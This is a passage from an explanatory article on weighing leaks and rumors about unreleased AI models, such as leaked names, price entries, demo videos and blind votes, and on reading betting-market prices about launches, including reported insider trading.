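| Someone confused it with Opus 5.5 | Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September | The same mistake would have to explain both traces, or happen twice |
| It was a placeholder | Every known number in the price entry matches an existing model | This doesn't explain the name on Anthropic's own page |
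| Someone forged it | Much of the evidence reached the public as screenshots | Several people reported seeing it, and MLflow's catalog had the price entry |

The six appearances on the Mythos page are weaker evidence than they seem. Web designers often store a product's name once and have software insert it throughout the page, so a single decision or typing error could have produced all six.

The price entry is also less informative than its detail suggests, because by 13 October anyone could have copied an existing entry and changed the name. Its three prices are identical to those of Fable 5.1 in the price table in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), published in November. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) explains that the $0.25 price for cached input was new in September, when Anthropic cut it from $1.00 and left its other prices unchanged. The context window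 and maximum output match those of Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, had already described.

A genuine advance entry would also show the old prices if Anthropic intended to keep them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copied placeholder always matches the old prices and a genuine entry matches them half the time. A match is then twice as likely with a placeholder as with a genuine entry, which makes the entry somewhat less credible but doesn't refute it.

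The cloud services also used the number 5.2. Microsoft (2026) announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for its Azure-based AI service on launch day. If the LiteLLM entry was based on real information from Azure, either the name changed in the four weeks after the entry or the entry referred to another model.

On 5 December, the model marketplace OpenRouter added Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but no 5.5, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic adds three Claude Mythos models to OpenRouter* (2026). The missing listing is only weak evidence that no 5.5 exists, because OpenRouter was slow to list the others. The same page gives 29 October as the release date of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. That can't be right for Mythos 5, because Anthropic introduced it alongside Fable 5, before Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Catalog dates can refer to events other than a release, and the October date may be the day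 someone created the records.

On the evening of 1 November, the most anyone could safely claim was that someone responsible for Anthropic's website had put the name Mythos 5.5 on a product page. It was reasonable to guess that Anthropic was preparing a new Mythos model. The claim "Fable 5.5 will come out this week at $10 and $50" combined four separate guesses.

### Scoring the November traces

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The rules below again come from hindsight.

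| Claim | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will soon release a new Fable or Mythos | Release by the end of November | True (9 November) |
| Its number will be 5.5 | Name at launch | False (5.2) |
| It will cost $10 for input and $50 for output | Launch prices, within 10% | False for 5.2 ($8 and $40), unknown for any later 5.5 |
| It will have a context window of 1 million tokens | Size at launch, within 10% | True, but the same as before |
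| The videos show Fable 5.5 | Anthropic or usage logs confirm it | Cannot be settled |
| OpenAI has a new model called GPT-6.2 Astra | Release under that name by the end of November | True (17 November) |
| It will come out soon | Release by the end of November | True |
| It beats Opus 5.5 in several areas | The claim names no tests | Cannot be settled |

Whether the timing claims were accurate depends on the deadline. With a limit of two weeks from 1 November, Anthropic's launch would count as on time, but OpenAI's would be two days late. A two-week deadline counted from 13 October, when the LiteLLM entry appeared, would have passed with no new Fable.

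Guessing the timing of a release is fairly easy when companies release models this often. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days apart. At that pace, a random two-week window would contain a new Fable about 20% of the time (14 divided by 69), though this is a rough estimate based on a single interval. People who had seen the same traces also predicted different dates. 爱范儿 reported that some expected the launch that week, others the next week and others in mid-November, in time for Anthropic's stock market debut. Those who expected it the next week were right.

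"gpt-6.2-astra" was a more impressive match. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) gives exactly that string as the name developers use to call the model. Also, 6.2 wasn't the obvious next number, because OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it.

The difference between the two names probably comes from where people found them. A name in a usage record normally means a working system has labeled at least one request with it. Someone may have typed a web page heading weeks before the company settled on a name, and an entry in an open-source price list may come from someone unconnected to the model's developer.

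A trace can also be incomplete. On 6 November, EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) still described the model's price as unknown. Readers who assumed it would match GPT-6 Astra's $10 and $50 would have been wrong, because OpenAI charged $8 and $40. Anthropic had announced the same prices for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. There is no public evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, but a company can change a price shortly before a launch more easily than it can change a model, so the LiteLLM prices may have matched OpenAI's plans in October.

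EconoTimes also mentioned a possible line-up of Astra, Sol and a cybersecurity model called Cyber. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Sol alongside Astra. Forlini (2026) noted on 9 November, in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, that OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Cyber. Outsiders can't tell whether the rumor was about that model or a newer one.

### What two hours with o1 revealed

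A name in a file reveals almost nothing about how good a model is. Using the model even briefly can reveal much more, as an access error at OpenAI showed in November 2024.

At the time, customers could use only o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. One Friday, users found that changing part of a web address gave them access to what seemed to be the full o1. The access lasted about two hours, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild*. One person gave the model a visual puzzle, which it solved in nearly two minutes. Another asked about a picture of a SpaceX rocket launch and got a detailed description of each part.

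These users learned that the model could reason about images, which they couldn't have learned from seeing "o1" in a list. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had been preparing limited outside access to o1 and had run into "an issue". This nearly confirmed which model people had used, though Tom's Guide noted that OpenAI hadn't explicitly done so. The full o1 that OpenAI released in December could analyze images.

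Other claims in the article had weaker support. It said the new model would be able to search the web and analyze data, but neither of its examples used these tools. It also mentioned theories that OpenAI had trained the full model from scratch and built the preview on an earlier GPT model. Asking the model questions for two hours could not have tested these theories.

Two impressive examples also couldn't measure how much better o1 was than its preview. A user with a prepared test could have done so, at least roughly. On the AIME mathematics exam, according to the scores OpenAI had published that September, the preview solved 44.6% of the problems at the first attempt and the full model 74.4%. Suppose someone had used the two hours to try 15 problems of similar difficulty and the model had solved 11. If p is the chance of solving each problem, the probability of that result is proportional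 to

p¹¹ × (1 − p)⁴

The likelihood at p = 0.744 is about 13 times the likelihood at p = 0.446, so a set of 15 problems would have been good evidence that this was a substantially stronger model. This assumes that the problems are equally hard and that the tester chose them in advance.

Early users may also see behavior that the company changes before launch. OpenAI, for example, was still revising GPT-6.2 Astra after the model's name appeared in Codex.

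### How selected demonstrations mislead

Soon after people found "Mythos 5.5", developers posted videos of work they said came from Fable 5.5. 爱范儿 describes several. One compared 3D scenes that Opus 5.5 and the supposed Fable 5.5 had made from the same prompts. Opus produced lakes, parks and fountains, while the other model produced growing cities, an erupting volcano and a rocket launch. Another video showed a Minecraft-style game with caves, deserts and an inventory. Its author said the model had built the game from a single prompt in one to two hours.

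None of the videos came with complete prompts, usage logs or source code, so viewers had to take on trust which model had done the work, how long it took and whether it succeeded on the first attempt. Some may well be genuine, since Anthropic released a new Fable eight days later and might have given some developers early access. But they could also show an existing model, or a project that a person had improved by hand.

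Even a genuine video is difficult to interpret without the number of attempts. Suppose that an old model builds a working game from one prompt 5% of the time and a new model does so 30% of the time (both numbers are invented). If the tester tries once, success is six times as likely with the new model. If the tester tries 20 times and posts the best result, the chances of having at least one success to post are

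old model: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

new model: 1 − 0.70²⁰ ≈ 99.9%

The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.6. The video looks the same in both cases, but in the second it is very weak evidence that the model is new or better. Choosing the prompts similarly weakens the evidence, because a tester can run ten comparisons and post the one where the preferred model won most clearly.

Companies select their evidence too. At the launch of Fable 5.2, Anthropic published praise from an engineer at the software company Vercel, who said the model had helped finish projects in a few days after his team had spent weeks on them with other models. Franzen pointed out that Anthropic had chosen these testimonials. The engineer may be right about his own projects, but readers can't tell how many other testers noticed little difference.

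The launch scores need similar care. One of the two new Claude models led on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's comparison, but several lines had no score for Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to add to a real project, Fable scored 49.1% at a very high effort setting and Carbon scored 41.1% at a medium one. The gap might be smaller at equal effort, but more effort doesn't always help. Fable scored lower on the same test at its maximum setting than one step below it.

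Willison tested GPT-6.2 Astra more openly on the day of its release. He asked it for his usual test picture, a pelican riding a bicycle, at several effort settings and compared the results with those of earlier models. The picture cost about 12 cents at high effort and 89 cents at maximum effort, and the maximum-effort version had finer feathers and a trailing red scarf. Someone who saw only that version would have overestimated how well the model draws at cheaper settings.

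He also asked Astra and Sol to animate the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot and stomping around New York. He published the prompt and both results, and thought both were worse than the versions by Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. These are one person's opinions about two odd tasks, so they don't measure overall ability. But other people can run the same prompts, and he included results unflattering to the new models.

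### Models without names

Developers sometimes let the public try an unreleased model without saying what it is. On some comparison sites, a user enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then turns the votes into ratings. In the common Elo system, originally designed for chess, a model with a rating d points higher than its opponent's should win with probability

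p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o about that often on some kinds of query in OpenAI's own comparisons, so even a new flagship may beat its predecessor only slightly more than half the time.

A blind vote is better evidence of quality than a selected video because users choose their own questions and don't know which model they are judging. But it takes many votes to detect a small lead. With n votes, the standard error of the winning share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 5 percentage points for 100 votes. A result of 57% would then have a 95% range of roughly 47% to 67%, which includes a tie. About 2,400 votes would reduce the margin to 2 points either way. Excited posts from the first evening of such a test usually describe only a few conversations.

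The votes also measure which answers people like, and users may prefer a confident or friendly answer to a more accurate one. If a developer enters several versions and later publicizes only the top scorer, luck will inflate the winning score. With ten equally good versions and a standard error of 10 rating points for each, the top one will on average appear about 15 points better than it is.

Asking an unnamed model who made it is a poor test, because the developer can instruct it to conceal its identity, and a model trained on text from another company's chatbot may give that company's name. Strong answers to other questions can narrow the list of possible developers, but they can't establish the product's name, price or release date.

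The Codex records were less useful for judging quality than a blind vote would have been, because an account's owner couldn't tell from a percentage for the whole account which answers came from GPT-6.2 Astra. Token Gremlin, the X account that posted the 19.8% screenshot, also claimed that the new model beat Opus 5.5 in several areas, but 凤凰网 reported no test to support this. Some people said they had called the model directly, and their prompts and complete replies could have been better evidence if they had published them.

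OpenAI itself added to the confusion on 3 November by publishing a score for another unnamed model. In a post about engineering, it reported results on BenchCAD 2.0, which tests whether a model can reconstruct 3D machine parts and identify connections on circuit boards. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting, and a "newer internal model" scored 0.875. Headlines reported a 47% increase, which is correct relative to GPT-6 Astra's score, but the absolute difference is 28 points on a 100-point scale.

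The timing led people to assume this was GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI didn't say so, and it had other unreleased models it could have tested. The score came directly from the developer, which named both the benchmark and the baseline. It was therefore good evidence that OpenAI had a model much better at this kind of engineering, but much weaker evidence about the product customers would get two weeks later.

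## Using betting markets and published forecasts

People who know a model's release date can leak it or bet on it. Users of sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi trade contracts on future events, and The Information notes that markets about AI products have become common on both. Readers can use the prices to estimate the probability that some rumors are true, especially those about launch dates.

### From a price to a probability

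A typical contract pays $1 if OpenAI releases a certain model by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of a release is 70%, the contract is worth 70 cents on average. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% will therefore buy at 59 cents and expect to make 11 cents. Such purchases push the price up, and sales by people who think it is too high push it down, so the price in cents is a rough estimate of the probability in percent.

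On 19 August 2026, two weeks before GPT-6 launched, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026) reported Polymarket prices of about 59 cents for a release by 15 September and about 72 cents for a release by 30 September. A release by the first date also counts for the second, so the prices imply a 59% chance of a launch by 15 September, 13% for the second half of the month, and 28% for later or never.

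For a day between the deadlines, the simplest assumption is that the chance of a launch is the same every day. If a contract costs p and has d days left, the chance of a launch within the first s days is

1 − (1 − p)^(s/d)

With 27 days left, the contract on a launch by 15 September implied a 59% chance. If the daily chance of a launch was constant, the chance of one by 3 September, 15 days away, was 1 − 0.41^(15/27), or about 39%. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September.

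The formula also shows that a contract's price can fall even when traders think a launch on any given day has become more likely. The 30 September contract cost about 78 cents in mid-July, with 77 days left, and 72 cents on 19 August, with 42 days left. If the daily chance hadn't changed, the price would have fallen further, to 1 − 0.22^(42/77), or about 56 cents. So, assuming the same chance for each remaining day, traders thought a launch on any given day more likely in August than in July. This may be because OpenAI's 7 August announcement that it was slowing the release over cybersecurity risks also confirmed that the model was far along.

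### Why the probability is only rough

When few people trade, a market may have no single price. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered seven ranges for the company's value. For the favorite, $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, a "Yes" contract cost 68.3 cents and a "No" contract 37.3 cents, which is more in total than the $1 the pair would pay. Buying "No" at 37.3 cents is the same as selling "Yes" at 62.7 cents, so any probability between about 63% and 68% was consistent with the offers. The site displayed the midpoint, 65.5%, but nobody could trade at that price. The "Yes" prices for all seven ranges added up to 111.5 cents, although only one of them could pay out $1.

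Fees widen this band. If a trade costs 2 cents in fees, someone who believes the chance is 70% has no reason to correct a price of 69 cents. Interest also matters for contracts that run a year or more, because buyers could have earned money elsewhere, but it makes little difference over a few weeks.

Vague settlement rules can do more damage. On Polymarket, someone proposes the outcome after the event or the deadline, anyone can dispute it, and holders of a digital token vote on disputes. The price therefore includes the chance that voters will read the rules differently from the trader. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found that 14 of 32 markets with documented insider trading were worded too ambiguously to classify, with difficult terms including "strike" and "custody".

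"Release" can be just as ambiguous when a launch takes several days, as GPT-6 Astra's did. According to 商傳媒, the GPT-6 contracts settled according to the release date OpenAI announced. Traders could still have disputed a contract ending on 3 September, though probably not one ending on 15 September. Names create a similar risk. Someone who correctly heard in 2024 that Orion was coming and bet on "GPT-5" would have lost when OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5.

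### Whether a launch is coming, and when

A betting-market price can correctly indicate that an event will happen and still be a poor guide to its date. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied this using Polymarket's complete trading record up to September 2026. They identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes and ceasefires, and dated each by the first public report. They checked how often the most heavily traded contract on the event already stood at 50 cents or more. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions, whose dates were known in advance.

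| Time before the news | Unscheduled events at 50 cents or more | Rate decisions at 50 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 43% | 98% |
| 1 day | 56% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 64% | not given |
| 1 minute | 78% | not given |

Many prices moved only in the last hours. The researchers acknowledge that some of that late movement may be a reaction to early reports they missed.

They also grouped contracts on the same question with different deadlines and measured how much more accurate the prices were than simple reference forecasts. Only about one eighth of the improvement came from predicting the date, and the rest came from predicting whether the event would happen at all. They then took the earliest deadline priced at 50 cents or more as the market's predicted date. For 42 events, that date was typically 18 days too late, and it was within three days of the event in only 11 cases.

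Fan and colleagues found that market prices predicted diplomatic talks much better than strikes. A day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, and 32 cents for strikes. The data covers only geopolitics, not AI launches. A launch falls somewhere between the two groups in the table, since the company picks the date in advance but usually keeps it secret. It may be closer to the talks because it involves cloud partners, reviewers and early customers, but that is a guess.

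To judge whether a launch is days away, it helps to look at all the deadlines together. A contract with ten days left also pays out if the launch comes on day eight, nine or ten, so its price overstates the chance of a launch within a week. Fan and colleagues used 50% as the threshold for warning of an event within seven days. With single contracts, 24% of the warnings were right, and they caught 44% of the events. Applying the formula above to the whole set of deadlines raised the share of correct warnings to 45% but caught only 19% of the events.

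The betting site Myriad gave GPT-6 a 39% chance of launching between 31 August and 6 September. Assuming a steady daily rate, Polymarket's price of 59 cents implied only a 14% chance for that week. GPT-6 did launch that week, as Myriad's traders expected, but luck could easily explain one correct forecast.

### How insiders move prices

Suppose an employee knows that a model will launch on Thursday, and a contract for a launch by Saturday costs 30 cents. Each contract the employee buys at that price will earn 70 cents, and a large enough purchase will push the public price toward $1. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once said he liked that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market," according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

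Insiders have good reasons to wait, however. Plans can change at the last minute, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and a late bet ties up money for less time. Someone who knows the exact date also earns more by betting on narrow questions, where the public knows least. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) compared 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen. Contracts for an exact day cost 10 cents on average, so a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of $9,000. Contracts covering more than a week cost 43 cents, so the same bet made $1,325.

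Not all informed traders are insiders. Nechepurenko summarizes research by Gómez-Cram and colleagues on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which found that 3.14% of them, about 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the truth. The researchers identified 1,950 accounts, roughly one in 900 of all those studied, as candidates for trading on non-public information. Many of the other informed traders may follow the news more closely or calculate better.

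### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

In the week before 11 December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. The bettors may have had inside knowledge, but an attentive outsider could have made the same bets, because Altman's "code red" message had already pointed to a new model.

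Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can follow a wallet (an account) without knowing who owns it. In a wider search, the financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Its criteria included the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The bets were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on Altman's job. Two days after the board dismissed him in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet from it again.

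The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history appeared and bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, said that this many new wallets making the same bet at once "raises a real question about whether the secret is getting out."

The 13 wallets could belong to 13 employees, to one employee trying to hide, or to one rich gambler with no inside knowledge. They could also belong to people who copied a bet they had seen, since the Anti-Corruption Data Collective describes tools that watch for suspicious trades and alert other users to join in. WIRED's account doesn't include how many new wallets bet large amounts on the wrong outcome, in this market and in others, and a reader would need that number to judge the cluster.

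Even a fairly accurate method for spotting insiders can produce mostly false alarms when insiders are rare. Suppose people take 10,000 positions on OpenAI events and 50 of them come from insiders. If a method flags 80% of the insiders' positions and only 1% of everyone else's, it flags 40 insider positions and about 100 others. Fewer than three in ten flags would be correct. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the true share of insiders.

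A perfect record doesn't prove inside knowledge either. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked at large bets on unlikely outcomes, meaning at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. In elections and similar markets, where inside knowledge is of little use, 11% of the wallets won at least 90% of such bets, many presumably because they placed only one and were lucky. In markets on decisions by small groups, such as military commands and central banks, the share was 18%. The difference suggests that some owners of these wallets had inside knowledge, but an outsider can't tell which ones.

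OpenAI provided better evidence. In early 2026 Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI could check the employee's identity and access, which a blockchain doesn't show. But it didn't publish the employee's name or trades, so the dismissal doesn't confirm that any of the 60 flagged wallets belonged to an insider.

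Kalshi can identify its users more easily than Polymarket can because it requires government-issued identification. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi noticed a user's "near-perfect" success in bets on videos by the YouTube star MrBeast and identified him as one of MrBeast's video editors. Kalshi suspended him for two years and fined him $20,000, though he had traded only about $4,000.

US authorities say a Google security engineer made more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). This is the largest accusation against an employee of an AI company, but it does not involve a model launch. The engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket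 Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Following suspicious wallets may not help ordinary readers much. Fan and colleagues identified accounts that had made significant profits by betting on dates, then tested whether those accounts' recent purchases helped predict an event within the next few days. The purchases did not improve on predictions based on current prices alone. Either prices already reflected what these traders knew, or most of them didn't know the date. The result concerns geopolitical markets as a whole and can't rule out insiders in a particular case.

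Polymarket changed its position in March 2026 and published rules against trading on stolen confidential information. If the rules work, the markets will be fairer, but prices before a launch may become less informative.

### Do events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time?

A market is well calibrated if events it prices at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other prices. In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before settlement, but this measured how often the price was on the right side of 50%, not calibration. Fan and colleagues point out that 74% of Polymarket's settled Yes/No markets ended in "No", so someone who always answered "No" would have been right about three times out of four without knowing anything about the events.

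Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration directly from 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The method fits a line that converts a price p into the frequency P with which such contracts actually paid out:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

With a at zero and b at 1, prices are perfectly calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favorites win more often than their prices imply. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before settlement, b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents has log-odds of 0.85, and multiplying by 1.83 gives 1.55, which is a probability of about 83%. For sports at the same distance, b was 1.04, and 70 cents meant about 71%. (Both conversions leave out a.)

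What a price means therefore depends on the market's subject, and technology launches were not among the subjects Le scored. On Polymarket, they fell into a mixed "Other" group with celebrity events and internet memes.

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Its sample includes 3,656 settled Polymarket markets on technology of all kinds. Purchases below 10 cents lost about 21% on average when every market counted equally, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained about 0.8%. At those rates of return, a contract bought at 5 cents would win about 4% of the time and one bought at 95 cents about 96%, an error of about one percentage point in each case.

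The loss on cheap contracts is also uncertain. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted every dollar equally instead of every market, they estimated a loss of 19%, with a 95% range from a loss of 42% to a gain of 4%. Fees don't seem to explain the pattern, because with all subjects combined, cheap contracts also lost money in markets without reported fees.

The August report on GPT-6 provides a very small test of betting prices on launches themselves. The table includes every price from the report that came with a clear question, and assumes that both sites counted the 3 September launch as the release.

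| Contract | Price | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by 30 September (July price) | 78% | True | 0.05 |
| Polymarket, by 30 September (August price) | 72% | True | 0.08 |
| Polymarket, by 15 September (August price) | 59% | True | 0.17 |
| Myriad, 31 August to 6 September (August price) | 39% | True | 0.37 |

The prices came out before the launch, so nobody selected them for being right. But all four depended on the same event, and a one-month delay would have made every one of them wrong. Testing whether launch markets are calibrated would take prices from dozens of separate launches, including planned ones that never happened. Myriad's score looks the worst only because its question was the hardest. A forecast of 14%, based on a steady daily rate, would have scored 0.73 for the same week.

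### Predicting what a model will be able to do

Forecasts of AI ability usually give a date for a milestone rather than a score for a named model. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links news stories to some of the best-known forecasts, such as a superhuman programmer by 2027, AI that passes every test by 2029 (from Nvidia's Jensen Huang), and "weakly general" AI by 2028. The last comes from Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities without betting money. These forecasts can guide expectations for the decade, but they don't show how much better next month's release will be.

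The most famous prediction before GPT-4 was about its size, and even a correct parameter count wouldn't have given a test score. For GPT-5, a reader could have estimated a score by drawing a straight line through those of earlier models. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, o3 75 days later on 16 April, and GPT-5 113 days after that. On the science test GPQA Diamond, o3-mini scored 79.7% and o3 scored 83.3%. Extending that line to GPT-5 gives a further gain of 3.6 × 113/75, or 5.4 points.

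| Test | o3-mini | o3 | Straight line for GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 79.7% | 83.3% | 88.7% | 85.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 61.0% | 69.1% | 81.3% | 74.9% |

The line was too high by 3 points on the first test and 6 on the second. A prediction of no improvement over o3 would have been too low by almost exactly the same amounts. The line was calculated in hindsight from only two earlier points, one of them from a smaller model, so it mainly shows how fragile such lines are. Straight lines also fail near the top of a scale because they eventually pass 100%.

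A measure without a maximum, such as METR's time horizon, suits extrapolation better, but its seven-month doubling trend was still far too low in February 2026. The trend gave about 4 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. Steady growth from GPT-5 to that level means doubling about every five months, which gives a little over 5 hours for February, only slightly better than the trend.

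OpenAI's pre-training loss departed from its trend even more sharply that year. Extrapolation works until developers change how they build models, and outsiders often learn about such a change only after the release.

### Questions that suit a market

Betting markets work best for questions with a public answer and a deadline, such as whether OpenAI will release a model with a certain name this month. Even then, the price is more useful when compared with how often the company usually releases models. In autumn 2026, for example, a 20-cent contract (implying a 20% chance) on a new Fable within two weeks would have added almost no information, because Anthropic's recent pace alone implied about the same chance.

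Market prices help much less with the claims that outsiders most want to check. Contracts on a model's size, its training method or events inside a laboratory would usually be impossible to settle for lack of public evidence. The outcome of a contract on whether a model is safe enough to release would depend on how the settlement rule was written.

Test scores are a missed opportunity for betting markets, because they become public. A useful contract could let people bet on whether OpenAI's next flagship will score at least 70 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index within 30 days of its launch, with all bets refunded if no flagship comes out by a fixed date. The rules would have to name the index version and the model's effort setting, since one model can have several scores.
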